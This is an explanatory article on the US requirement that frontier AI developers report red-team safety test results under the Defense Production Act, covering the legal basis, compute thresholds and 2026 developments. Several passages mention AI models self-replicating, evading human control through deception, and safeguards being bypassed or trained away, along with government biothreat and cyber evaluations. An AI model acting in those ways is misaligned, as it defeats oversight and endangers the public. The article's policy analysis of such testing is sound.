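# Safety test reports from AI companies under the Defense Production Act

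## The announcement of January 2024 and what it meant

In January 2024 the United States government began requiring developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to report their safety test results to the Department of Commerce. It used the Defense Production Act (the Act), a 1950 law that lets the president direct, fund and gather information from private industry for national defense. President Joe Biden had called for the reports in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (the 2023 order). The requirement is no longer in force. President Donald Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing paper for Congress.

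The announcement came on 29 January 2024. It is separate from the August 2026 briefing, at which the White House told AI companies about a framework for voluntary reviews of their models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* covered that briefing the same day.

### The news of 29 January

The Associated Press carried the story that morning. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, wrote that the White House AI Council, which included top officials from many federal departments, would meet that day to review progress on the three-month-old 2023 order. The trade papers C4ISRNET and Federal Times used that headline. Other outlets ran the same text under different headlines, such as The Star's *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* (2024), a day later. The council was to review tasks that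 Biden had told agencies to finish within 90 days, and Boak listed the reporting mandate first.

The Commerce Department acted two days before the 90-day deadline of 28 January. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys of defense-related industries, issued a mandatory survey to AI companies on 26 January, according to a later BIS statement in the Federal Register (2024). The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford University that companies would have to tell her department "every time they train a new large language model" and hand over the safety data. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a Wired article reposted by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, reports her remarks. She overstated the requirement, since the 2023 order covered only models above a very high threshold of computing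 power. Raimondo did not say what the government might do with the information.

The White House's own summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), was blunter than the news story, stating that agencies had used the Act to "compel" the reports. Owners of large computing clusters, networked machines able to train such models together, also had to report those clusters.

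Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, explained to Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public", and that the president had been very clear that companies needed to meet that bar. Buchanan was describing a stronger requirement than the administration had imposed. The reporting provisions in section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) do not prohibit release, so a company could have sent the Commerce Department an alarming result and released the model the next day without breaching them.

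Boak also reported a second gap, which was that companies had committed to a set of categories for their safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard within those categories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had until 26 July 2024 to write one. Some people working with NIST told Wired that it lacked the money or expertise to do the job adequately. Until a standard existed, two companies could test for the same danger with different tasks and scoring, and officials would have had trouble comparing the results.

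### What a safety test looks like

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. In January 2024, the obvious examples were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Such a model acquires its abilities by training on very large amounts of text and other data, and its developers discover much of what it can do by testing it afterwards. The 2023 order uses the term *dual-use foundation model* for a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon.

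Red-team testing is a structured attempt to find dangerous abilities or flaws in an AI system by acting as an adversary would. Biden's order required companies to share any results they already had on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. In this setting, a safety test report is a company's account to the government of its red-team results and what it did about them.

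Two days after the announcement, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a test on the first of those subjects. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

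Experts with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and added that information alone is not enough to build a weapon.

This result is somewhat reassuring, but less than it first appears. With only 25 people in each arm, the study could have detected only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged. The company had also chosen 8 out of 10 as the score that would be cause for concern, and on almost every task more people reached it with the model than without, though again the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI was unsure how large a gain would count as a meaningful increase in risk. An official who received this result in a report would have faced the same question, and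 no federal standard existed to answer it.

Newer models have produced more worrying results. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" on chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the company's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. The open question for Anthropic's testers is now whether a model can replace or greatly speed up an expert.

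### Why collect results that companies already hold

In early 2024, outsiders knew little about frontier models. Neither OpenAI nor Google had disclosed how much computing power went into its leading model, and OpenAI had been reluctant to discuss its work on a successor to GPT-4. Companies could publish their test results, as OpenAI did with its biology study, or keep them private.

In September 2024, when BIS proposed to make the reports quarterly, it explained more fully why it wanted them. Makers of military equipment were already using AI models, and BIS expected they would need to build dual-use foundation models into their products to stay competitive. Before relying on such a model where an accident could kill someone, officials would want to know how its developer had tested it and how well it was protected against tampering. They would also want early warning of any ability that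 a hostile state or terrorist group could use. Each developer has full information only about its own models, but with reports from all of them, the government could count the firms in the field and judge whether the defense industry needed new investment or safeguards. BIS based its whole argument on defense needs, presumably because section 705 of the Act, the power it relied on, exists to serve them.

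Outside experts who spoke to Wired mostly approved. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thought it reasonable for the government to know what AI companies were up to, given the billions they were spending and their own executives' warnings about superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, welcomed the reports but wanted legislation to follow. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that a model can be dangerous without crossing any particular threshold of training compute. A developer would not have had to report a dangerous model that fell below the government's threshold.

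### Reporting, testing, access and permission

Under the requirement of January 2024, AI developers had to report test results to the government. They did not have to run tests, let the government test their models, or get permission before releasing them, though people often confuse these demands.

The 2023 order required companies to report test results to the government but did not instruct them to run tests. Until NIST issued guidance, the order covered the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on the listed subjects, so a company that had never tested its model for biological risk would have had no result to send. The wording for the period after NIST's guidance is a little less clear, because it refers to a model's performance in tests based on that guidance and so seems to presume that the company has run some.

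A company that is required to run tests must look for dangers whether or not it wants to know about them. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still treated a federal testing requirement as something for Congress to consider. It pointed to a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

**Letting the government test a model** means giving public employees access to it so they can run their own tests. The Commerce Department began this testing in 2024 through its new AI Safety Institute, under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* rightly lists this work separately from the compulsory reports. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and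 Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and continued the testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the scheme, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* put the center's total at more than 40 assessments. The center's independence has since come into question. By November 2026 it had become CAISSI, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

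A British test shows the value of direct access to models. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), staff at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tested three OpenAI models on the same simulated company network, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers intended, so the results are little guide to how well the models could break in from outside. But because one team set all three models the same task, their scores can be compared, which might not be true of results in companies' separate reports, since those have no common standard.

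Under a **licensing** rule, a company must wait for an agency's approval before releasing a model. No such rule existed in 2024. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), set up voluntary access for the government before release and states that the section doing so must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* recounts how, within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models with foreign nationals. Anthropic temporarily disabled access to both and made changes to meet the government's objections. The White House also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). For the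 companies, these interventions came close to a permission requirement, but they had no basis in the 2024 reporting requirement, which Trump had ended more than a year earlier. The public could not check what the voluntary framework involved, because the White House had still not released it on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

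| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the 2023 order, which gives the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports | Federal Register |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS issues a mandatory survey to AI companies | Federal Register |
| 29 January 2024 | The White House announces the requirement and the Associated Press reports it | White House; Boak |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS proposes quarterly reports | Federal Register |
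| October 2024 | The Commerce Department confirms that companies have reported red-team results, training plans and computing clusters | Commerce Department |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump rescinds the 2023 order | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to voluntary government testing before release; OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiate their agreements | Tom's Hardware |
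| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework | Federal Register |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department bars Anthropic from sharing two models with foreign nationals | The Straits Times |
| 4 August 2026 | The White House briefs AI companies on the voluntary framework | Semafor |
| 10 September 2026 | The framework remains unpublished | CBS News |
| 8 November 2026 | News breaks that the White House has drawn staff of the US testing center into informal reporting | PBS News |
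| 1 December 2026 | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its cyber tests of OpenAI's models | AI Security Institute |

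## How the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information

The 2023 order relied on Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from private companies. BIS had already used this power for years to send manufacturers compulsory questionnaires. It uses these industrial base surveys to judge whether an industry can support the national defense. The AI survey of January 2024 took the same legal form, although some of its subject matter was new.

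### A law for the Korean War

Congress enacted the Act on 8 September 1950, less than three months after war broke out in Korea. It modeled the law on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which had given the government broad control over industry during the Second World War. Much of that authority had lapsed after 1945, and President Harry Truman wanted it back. The original law had seven parts, or titles, according to Neenan and Nicastro's 2023 report for Congress, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. Four of them gave the president power to requisition property, fix wages and prices, settle some labor disputes and control credit. Congress let those four lapse in 1953.

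Title I, the best known of the three surviving titles, lets the president order a company to fill a defense contract ahead of its other work. The Department of Defense uses this power routinely, putting a priority rating in virtually every eligible contract. Other departments have used it in emergencies. Agencies invoked Title I at least 73 times for the COVID-19 pandemic between March 2020 and September 2021. The title also covers allocation, or deciding who gets scarce materials, services or facilities, but as of 2023 no president had taken a new allocation action since the end of the Cold War.

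Title III lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, commit to buying their output or install equipment in their factories. In September 2023, for example, the Department of Defense made a $90 million agreement with the Albemarle Corporation to expand lithium mining in the United States.

Title VII, "General Provisions", contains the Act's definitions and expiry clause, the government's power to review foreign takeovers, and some legal protection for competitors that cooperate under a government-approved agreement. It also contains Section 705.

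The power to demand information originally supported the Act's other powers. An official cannot enforce a price ceiling without seeing what companies charge, and the 1942 law had included a similar power for similar purposes. Section 705 now appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, and the historical notes there mention information that the Office of Price Stabilization had obtained under it by 1953. Price controls ended that year, but section 705 remained, and its wording still links the information the government can demand to carrying out the Act.

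Section 705 is also easier to use than the Act's neighboring powers. Before buying goods under Title III, the president must normally determine that a shortfall in American industry threatens national defense. Section 705 requires neither a shortfall nor an emergency.

### What section 705 permits

The president may demand information from "any person". In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, that term includes individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and other organized groups, as well as state and local governments. A company does not need a defense contract to be covered. The Act's definition of the domestic industrial base also includes businesses that could reasonably be expected to supply defense needs, in peacetime as well as in war. An AI developer could not have avoided a survey simply because it sold only to consumers.

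The president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation places a continuing duty on everyone it covers, while a subpoena is a formal demand to a particular recipient. The words "or otherwise" allow less formal methods, such as a questionnaire with a covering letter. BIS used a questionnaire for AI companies in January 2024 and proposed a regulation that September.

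Section 705 also lets the government require reports, make companies keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, premises and property. Under this wording, officials could in principle have inspected an AI company's offices, which would have been more intrusive than the reporting Biden ordered. But all of these powers are for getting information, and nothing in the section lets an official stop a company from releasing a product.

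The information must be "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion, to enforcing or administering the Act. This test is broad, but the government still has to connect its questions to one of the Act's purposes. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of how well American industry can meet defense needs. BIS dates its own assessments from 1986, so the amendment seems to have confirmed an existing practice. The 2003 sentence became the main legal support for the AI survey, and lawyers later disputed whether it covers safety tests.

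The president must issue regulations that allow an inquiry only after two conditions are met. Someone with the proper authority must define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. BIS reads the second condition narrowly and believes it may use a survey to request information that another agency holds, as long as BIS itself cannot get it.

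If a company doesn't answer a survey, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company defies the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and the court can punish further disobedience as contempt. Willfully failing to do what the section requires is also a crime, with a maximum penalty in the U.S. Code of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. In 1992, Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000, and it has not changed it since. For a company spending billions of dollars on computing, $10,000 is a trivial amount, so the contempt power and the possibility of prison for an executive are probably the stronger threats.

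The power lasts while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. The extra two years matter because most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress had done so 53 times by 2023, often for short periods.

### The secrecy rule and its exception

Section 705(d) forbids the government to publish or disclose information a company supplies if the president deems it confidential or the company asked for confidential treatment. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to answer.

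BIS treats every survey response as confidential, even if the company does not request it. It also considers the responses exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. When BIS publishes survey findings, it combines the answers so that readers cannot identify individual companies.

The government may release confidential information only after determining that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wanted to publish a worrying AI test result would have had to make that determination. Public curiosity would not have been enough, nor would a general belief that customers deserve to know about a product's risks.

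It is less clear how far the rule limits sharing within the government. In 1953, Congress added a paragraph for price-control records that expressly barred disclosure to most other federal agencies. Congress removed it in 1992, and the present text has no such express bar. BIS promises only that it will not share responses outside the government, except in aggregate form. AI companies could therefore expect BIS to keep their answers from competitors and journalists, but they had less reason to assume that it would keep them from other agencies.

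### The meaning of national defense

The reach of the whole Act depends on what counts as national defense. The current definition in the U.S. Code covers programs for:

- military and energy production or construction;
- military aid to foreign countries, or help with their critical infrastructure;
- homeland security, stockpiling and space; and
- any activity directly related to these.

It also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

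The 1950 definition of "national defense" was much closer to the term's ordinary meaning. It covered the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. Congress then widened it in stages, adding space in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. As a result, presidents can now use the Act for hurricanes and pandemics.

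Two of the later additions are relevant to AI: homeland security, which includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks, and critical infrastructure, which includes "cyber-based" systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. A model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or help a hacker shut down a power grid, has some connection to both. But to demand information under section 705, the government must also show that it needs the information to administer the Act.

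### From the president to BIS

The Act gives its powers to the president. President Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) delegates most of them to the heads of departments. The law firm Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls this order the government's "operating manual" for the Act. President Trump amended the order in March 2026, but the change concerned energy supplies.

Under section 104(d) of the 2012 order, the secretary of commerce must analyze whether industries can support the national defense. Section 802 delegates most of the president's Title VII powers, including the section 705 powers used for surveys, to the heads of agencies carrying out work under the order, who may delegate them further. The secretary of commerce has delegated the survey power to BIS, a bureau led by an under secretary.

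The order grants the power of subpoena for Part II (priorities and allocation), Part III (funding of production) and a few other tasks. It doesn't list Part I, which contains the instruction to study industries, but BIS still claims the power to enforce its surveys by subpoena. BIS could argue that the word "include" at the start of the list suggests the list is incomplete, or that the studies guide decisions under Parts II and III. The omission would matter only if a company refused a survey and challenged the subpoena that followed.

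BIS published its procedures in the Federal Register (2015) as 15 CFR Part 702. The proposal drew only two public comments. One called the Act outdated, and the other digressed into insurance law and the constitutional rights of corporations. BIS replied that the Act's future was up to Congress, and it made no changes to the proposed text.

Under the regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reprints on the web page for a survey of drug-ingredient makers, a company must reply completely and by the deadline. BIS treats a reply as noncompliant if it gives only totals where the survey asked for specifics. A private nondisclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering. BIS generally extends deadlines by two weeks at most, and the original deadline still applies while it considers a request.

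BIS may excuse a company that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the industry under study, or has been in business for less than a year. The one-year exemption suits a small parts supplier with no accounts to report better than it suits an AI company, which can buy a great deal of computing power in its first year if it has rich backers. But the exemption is discretionary, so BIS could have refused it.

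### Earlier surveys of other industries

Mandatory surveys were common by 2024. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, on subjects that include healthcare products, strategic materials and NASA's rocket engines. When BIS sought to renew its paperwork clearance in 2025, its *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* estimated that the bureau would survey about 28,000 companies a year and that each would need 8 to 14 hours to answer. The same document lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" alongside studies of flu vaccines, drug ingredients and computer chips.

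The same document suggests that the requirement to respond is less strict in practice than in the regulations. When BIS estimated the cost to industry, it assumed that only 21,000 of the 28,000 companies (75 percent) would answer the survey, although the law requires all of them to.

Its survey of the American microelectronics industry is a good example of the usual kind. Congress ordered the study in a 2021 defense law and specifically told the Commerce Department to use section 705. The form, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, carries the warning "RESPONSE TO THIS SURVEY IS REQUIRED BY LAW". It went to organizations that design, make or distribute microelectronics in the United States. BIS asked them about:

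- mergers and acquisitions;
- what they could produce, and the critical inputs they needed;
- research and development;
- finances and employment; and
- the difficulties facing the industry.

Companies had 30 days to reply, and BIS expected the work to take 12 to 16 hours. Most of these questions concerned facts that a company's finance and operations staff would already have on file.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a second chip survey in January 2024, the same month as the AI survey. BIS questioned a representative sample of American industry about older types of chip made by Chinese companies, according to its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. These chips are cheap and go into cars, medical devices, telephone networks and many other products. Officials worried that Chinese producers would flood the market and leave American buyers dependent on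 them. *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips* (2024) reports that about half of the companies surveyed could not tell whether their products contained Chinese-made chips.

Parts of the AI survey look ordinary beside BIS's earlier surveys. BIS had asked other industries about their production capacity and their research and development for years, and a computing cluster is a kind of production capacity, while a planned training run is a kind of research and development. BIS had also looked for a security risk before, in its survey of Chinese chips.

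The request for red-team results was a bigger departure from BIS's standard questions, which are about the health of an industry: whether its companies are profitable, what they can make, and who supplies them. A red-team result describes the harm a product might do if someone misused it. Officials can learn something about a model's military value from its ability to find flaws in software, but they learn little about whether its maker could fill a defense order.

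BIS told chip companies that it would collect their information only once, whereas Biden's order called for information from AI developers "on an ongoing basis", as BIS noted in the Federal Register when it proposed quarterly reports.

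## The October 2023 order: who had to report, and what

The 2023 order turned some of the promises that AI companies had made a few months earlier into a reporting requirement. Which developers had to report depended on the amount of computation used to train their models.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 seven companies agreed at the White House to voluntary safety commitments. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a privacy group, names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The administration was already working on an executive order, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence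 Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the companies' eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team new models for major public releases, with help from independent experts, and to publish reports on what they found. They also promised to share information about dangerous abilities with one another and with governments, and to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who find flaws, ways to identify AI-generated images and sound, research on bias and privacy, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

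This agreement was a weak source of information for the government. It covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model released by July 2023. Companies promised a report when they released a model, but they did not promise to tell anyone that they were about to train one. The agreement set no penalty for breaking a promise, and it did not bind companies that had not signed. The fifteen signatories did not include xAI, which later trained the first model known to exceed the 2023 order's main threshold.

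The July text describes the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on much the same issues came into force. Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Harris said in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that promises were not enough because, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, public safety and democracy. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said companies "can't grade their own homework", according to Connecticut Public's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI* (2023). The article also reported that the White House still lacked enforcement power overall and was looking to Congress for it. Some outside experts had wanted binding rules from the start.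 In July, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that must lead to regulation, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the order told the secretary of commerce to require information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so the requirement applied even to companies that were only planning a model. Companies had to report to "the Federal Government", but Covington's lawyers pointed out that week that the order did not say which agency or office should receive the information.

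Developers had to report on three matters:

- any ongoing or planned work to train, develop or produce a dual-use foundation model, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them; and
- how the model performed in red-team testing, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the test results.

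The report on training plans could give officials months of warning about a model before anyone could test it. It covered security because an attacker who tampers with training, for instance by adding corrupted data, might introduce a flaw that later tests miss. Companies had to report both ownership and possession of weights because a cloud company may store weights that belong to a customer, and a thief could steal the model from either company.

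Until NIST issued its testing guidance, companies had to report red-team results on four subjects. These closely follow the July commitments but are narrower in places.

| Subject | Red-team testing promised in July 2023 | Results due under the order's interim list |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Biological weapons only, and only their development, acquisition and use by non-state actors |
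| Hacking | Finding, exploiting and making operational use of software vulnerabilities | Finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits |
| Acting through other systems | Effects of tool use, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
| Copying itself | Self-replication | Self-replication or propagation |
| Social harm | Bias and discrimination | Not listed |

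The interim list has some odd omissions. It leaves out chemical and radiological weapons, even though the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions both. It also leaves out tests of deception, although the definition mentions models that evade human control through deception. Because the item on biological weapons concerned non-state actors, a company could have left out a test of how much its model would help a government's weapons program.

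The interim text did not require any tests, which many accounts of the order missed. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) said companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before they could be used, and share "rigorous independent test results". The order contained no approval step and did not require independent testers. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) promised the results of "all red-team safety tests", which was broader than the four interim subjects. Covington's lawyers also wrote that the order required red-teaming.

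Under the interim text, companies still chose the tests, ran them and reported the results themselves. A cautious lawyer might have advised a company not to test, since it would then have had no unfavorable results to report. The July commitments countered that incentive, because the companies that signed them had already promised to test for nearly the same dangers. The overlap suggests that the order's drafters expected to collect results that companies were producing anyway.

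### The duty on owners of computing clusters

The order separately required companies, individuals and other organizations to report any "potential large-scale computing cluster" they acquired, developed or possessed, along with its location and computing power.

Owners had to report their clusters regardless of how they used them, so even a cloud company that trained no models of its own had to report. A developer that rented a cluster had to report its model. Officials could have compared the two sets of reports and asked questions if a cluster large enough to train a frontier model had no matching training plan.

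Section 4.2(c) of the order also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. That provision relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, not the Defense Production Act.

### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as an AI model with five features:

- **Broad training data.** The developer trained it on a wide range of material, such as text from much of the internet, rather than on one narrow collection such as a hospital's X-rays.
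- **Self-supervision.** The model generally learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word in a sentence, so people do not have to label each example.
- **Size.** It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The order gives no exact minimum.
- **Generality.** People can apply it across a wide range of contexts.
- **Dangerous ability.** It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

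The order gives three examples of dangerous abilities. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets, or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The list is not exhaustive, because the order introduces it with "such as".

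A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. This was sensible, because users sometimes find ways around safeguards, and someone who steals the weights can try to train the safeguards away. Similarly, the phrase about easy modification meant that a developer could not escape the definition by releasing a harmless version that a modest amount of further training would make dangerous.

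The final feature was hard to apply early on because the duty to report started before there was a model to test. Covington found it unclear how the government would decide which models qualified, and advised companies to ask. To address this problem, the order added thresholds that a company could calculate in advance.

### The thresholds

Section 4.2(b) told the secretary of commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, these thresholds applied:

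| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model in general | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with the machines in one datacenter and networking of over 100 Gbit/s |

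The number 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. An integer operation is one calculation with whole numbers, and a floating-point operation is one calculation with numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Most AI training consists of floating-point operations. The order counted both kinds so that developers could not avoid the threshold by using a different kind of arithmetic.

The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. This was presumably because a much smaller specialized model could be dangerous in biology.

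The first two thresholds measure the total work done in training, while the third measures how fast a cluster can work, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The cluster rule applied only to machines in a single datacenter, so an owner who split the same chips between two sites could have stayed below the threshold. BIS proposed a different cluster threshold in September 2024.

### Which models crossed the line

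A standard estimate of training compute is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

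6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38 percent of the threshold, although the model was one of the largest with published details. To reach 10^26, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters, or just over a trillion parameters with the same data.

The best-known models of January 2024 were also below the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 and that Google used about 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra. The threshold was evidently meant for the next generation of models. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass it was Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, which xAI released in February 2025, the month after Trump rescinded the order. While the order was in force, the general threshold therefore mattered mainly for models that companies were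 planning or training. These probably included Grok-3, since a training run of that size takes months.

It is unclear whether the biological threshold applied to models that did not fit the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. By the same formula, training a protein model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is over the biological threshold. But the model has far fewer than "tens of billions" of parameters, its data is not broad, and it may be useless outside biology, so it does not fit the definition. Section 4.2(b) applied the reporting requirements to "any model" above the threshold, which suggests that the developer would have had to report. Covington, however, took the order to cover models that presented a serious risk and also met the technical conditions. If a model had to meet the whole definition as well as the threshold,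 the lower biological threshold would have covered very few models.

### How large a reportable cluster was

The H100, made by Nvidia, was the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives its peak speed as 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The chip processes 8-bit numbers faster because they are less precise and take up half as much memory. The paper also estimates that each chip cost $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of servers and networking, and that developers achieve 20 to 60 percent of peak speed in practice.

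From those figures, a cluster at the threshold would look like this:

| | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips needed for 10^20 operations per second | About 101,000 | About 50,500 |
| Cost of the hardware | $2.4–4.8 billion | $1.2–2.4 billion |
| Time to reach 10^26 operations at full speed | 11.6 days | 11.6 days |
| Time at 60 percent of full speed | 19 days | 19 days |
| Time at 20 percent of full speed | 58 days | 58 days |

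The order did not specify a number format, and its definition of a floating-point operation covered numbers of any precision. An owner of 60,000 H100s therefore exceeded the threshold only if officials counted 8-bit operations rather than 16-bit ones. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest using the faster, 8-bit figure. A cluster of 50,500 H100s would qualify on that basis, but training a model with 16-bit numbers would halve its speed, and it would take 39 to 116 days to reach 10^26 operations.

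A developer could also train a reportable model on a cluster that was too small to report. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 20,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about five months. Officials would then have learned of the training only from the developer's report, with no cluster report to check it against.

### The case for compute as a trigger

The government cared about what a model could do. Compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measures that only indirectly, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that it is the best first filter available. The paper begins with scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to bring greater abilities, and a more able model can do more harm if someone misuses it. It is also likely to attract more users, so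 a failure could do more harm too.

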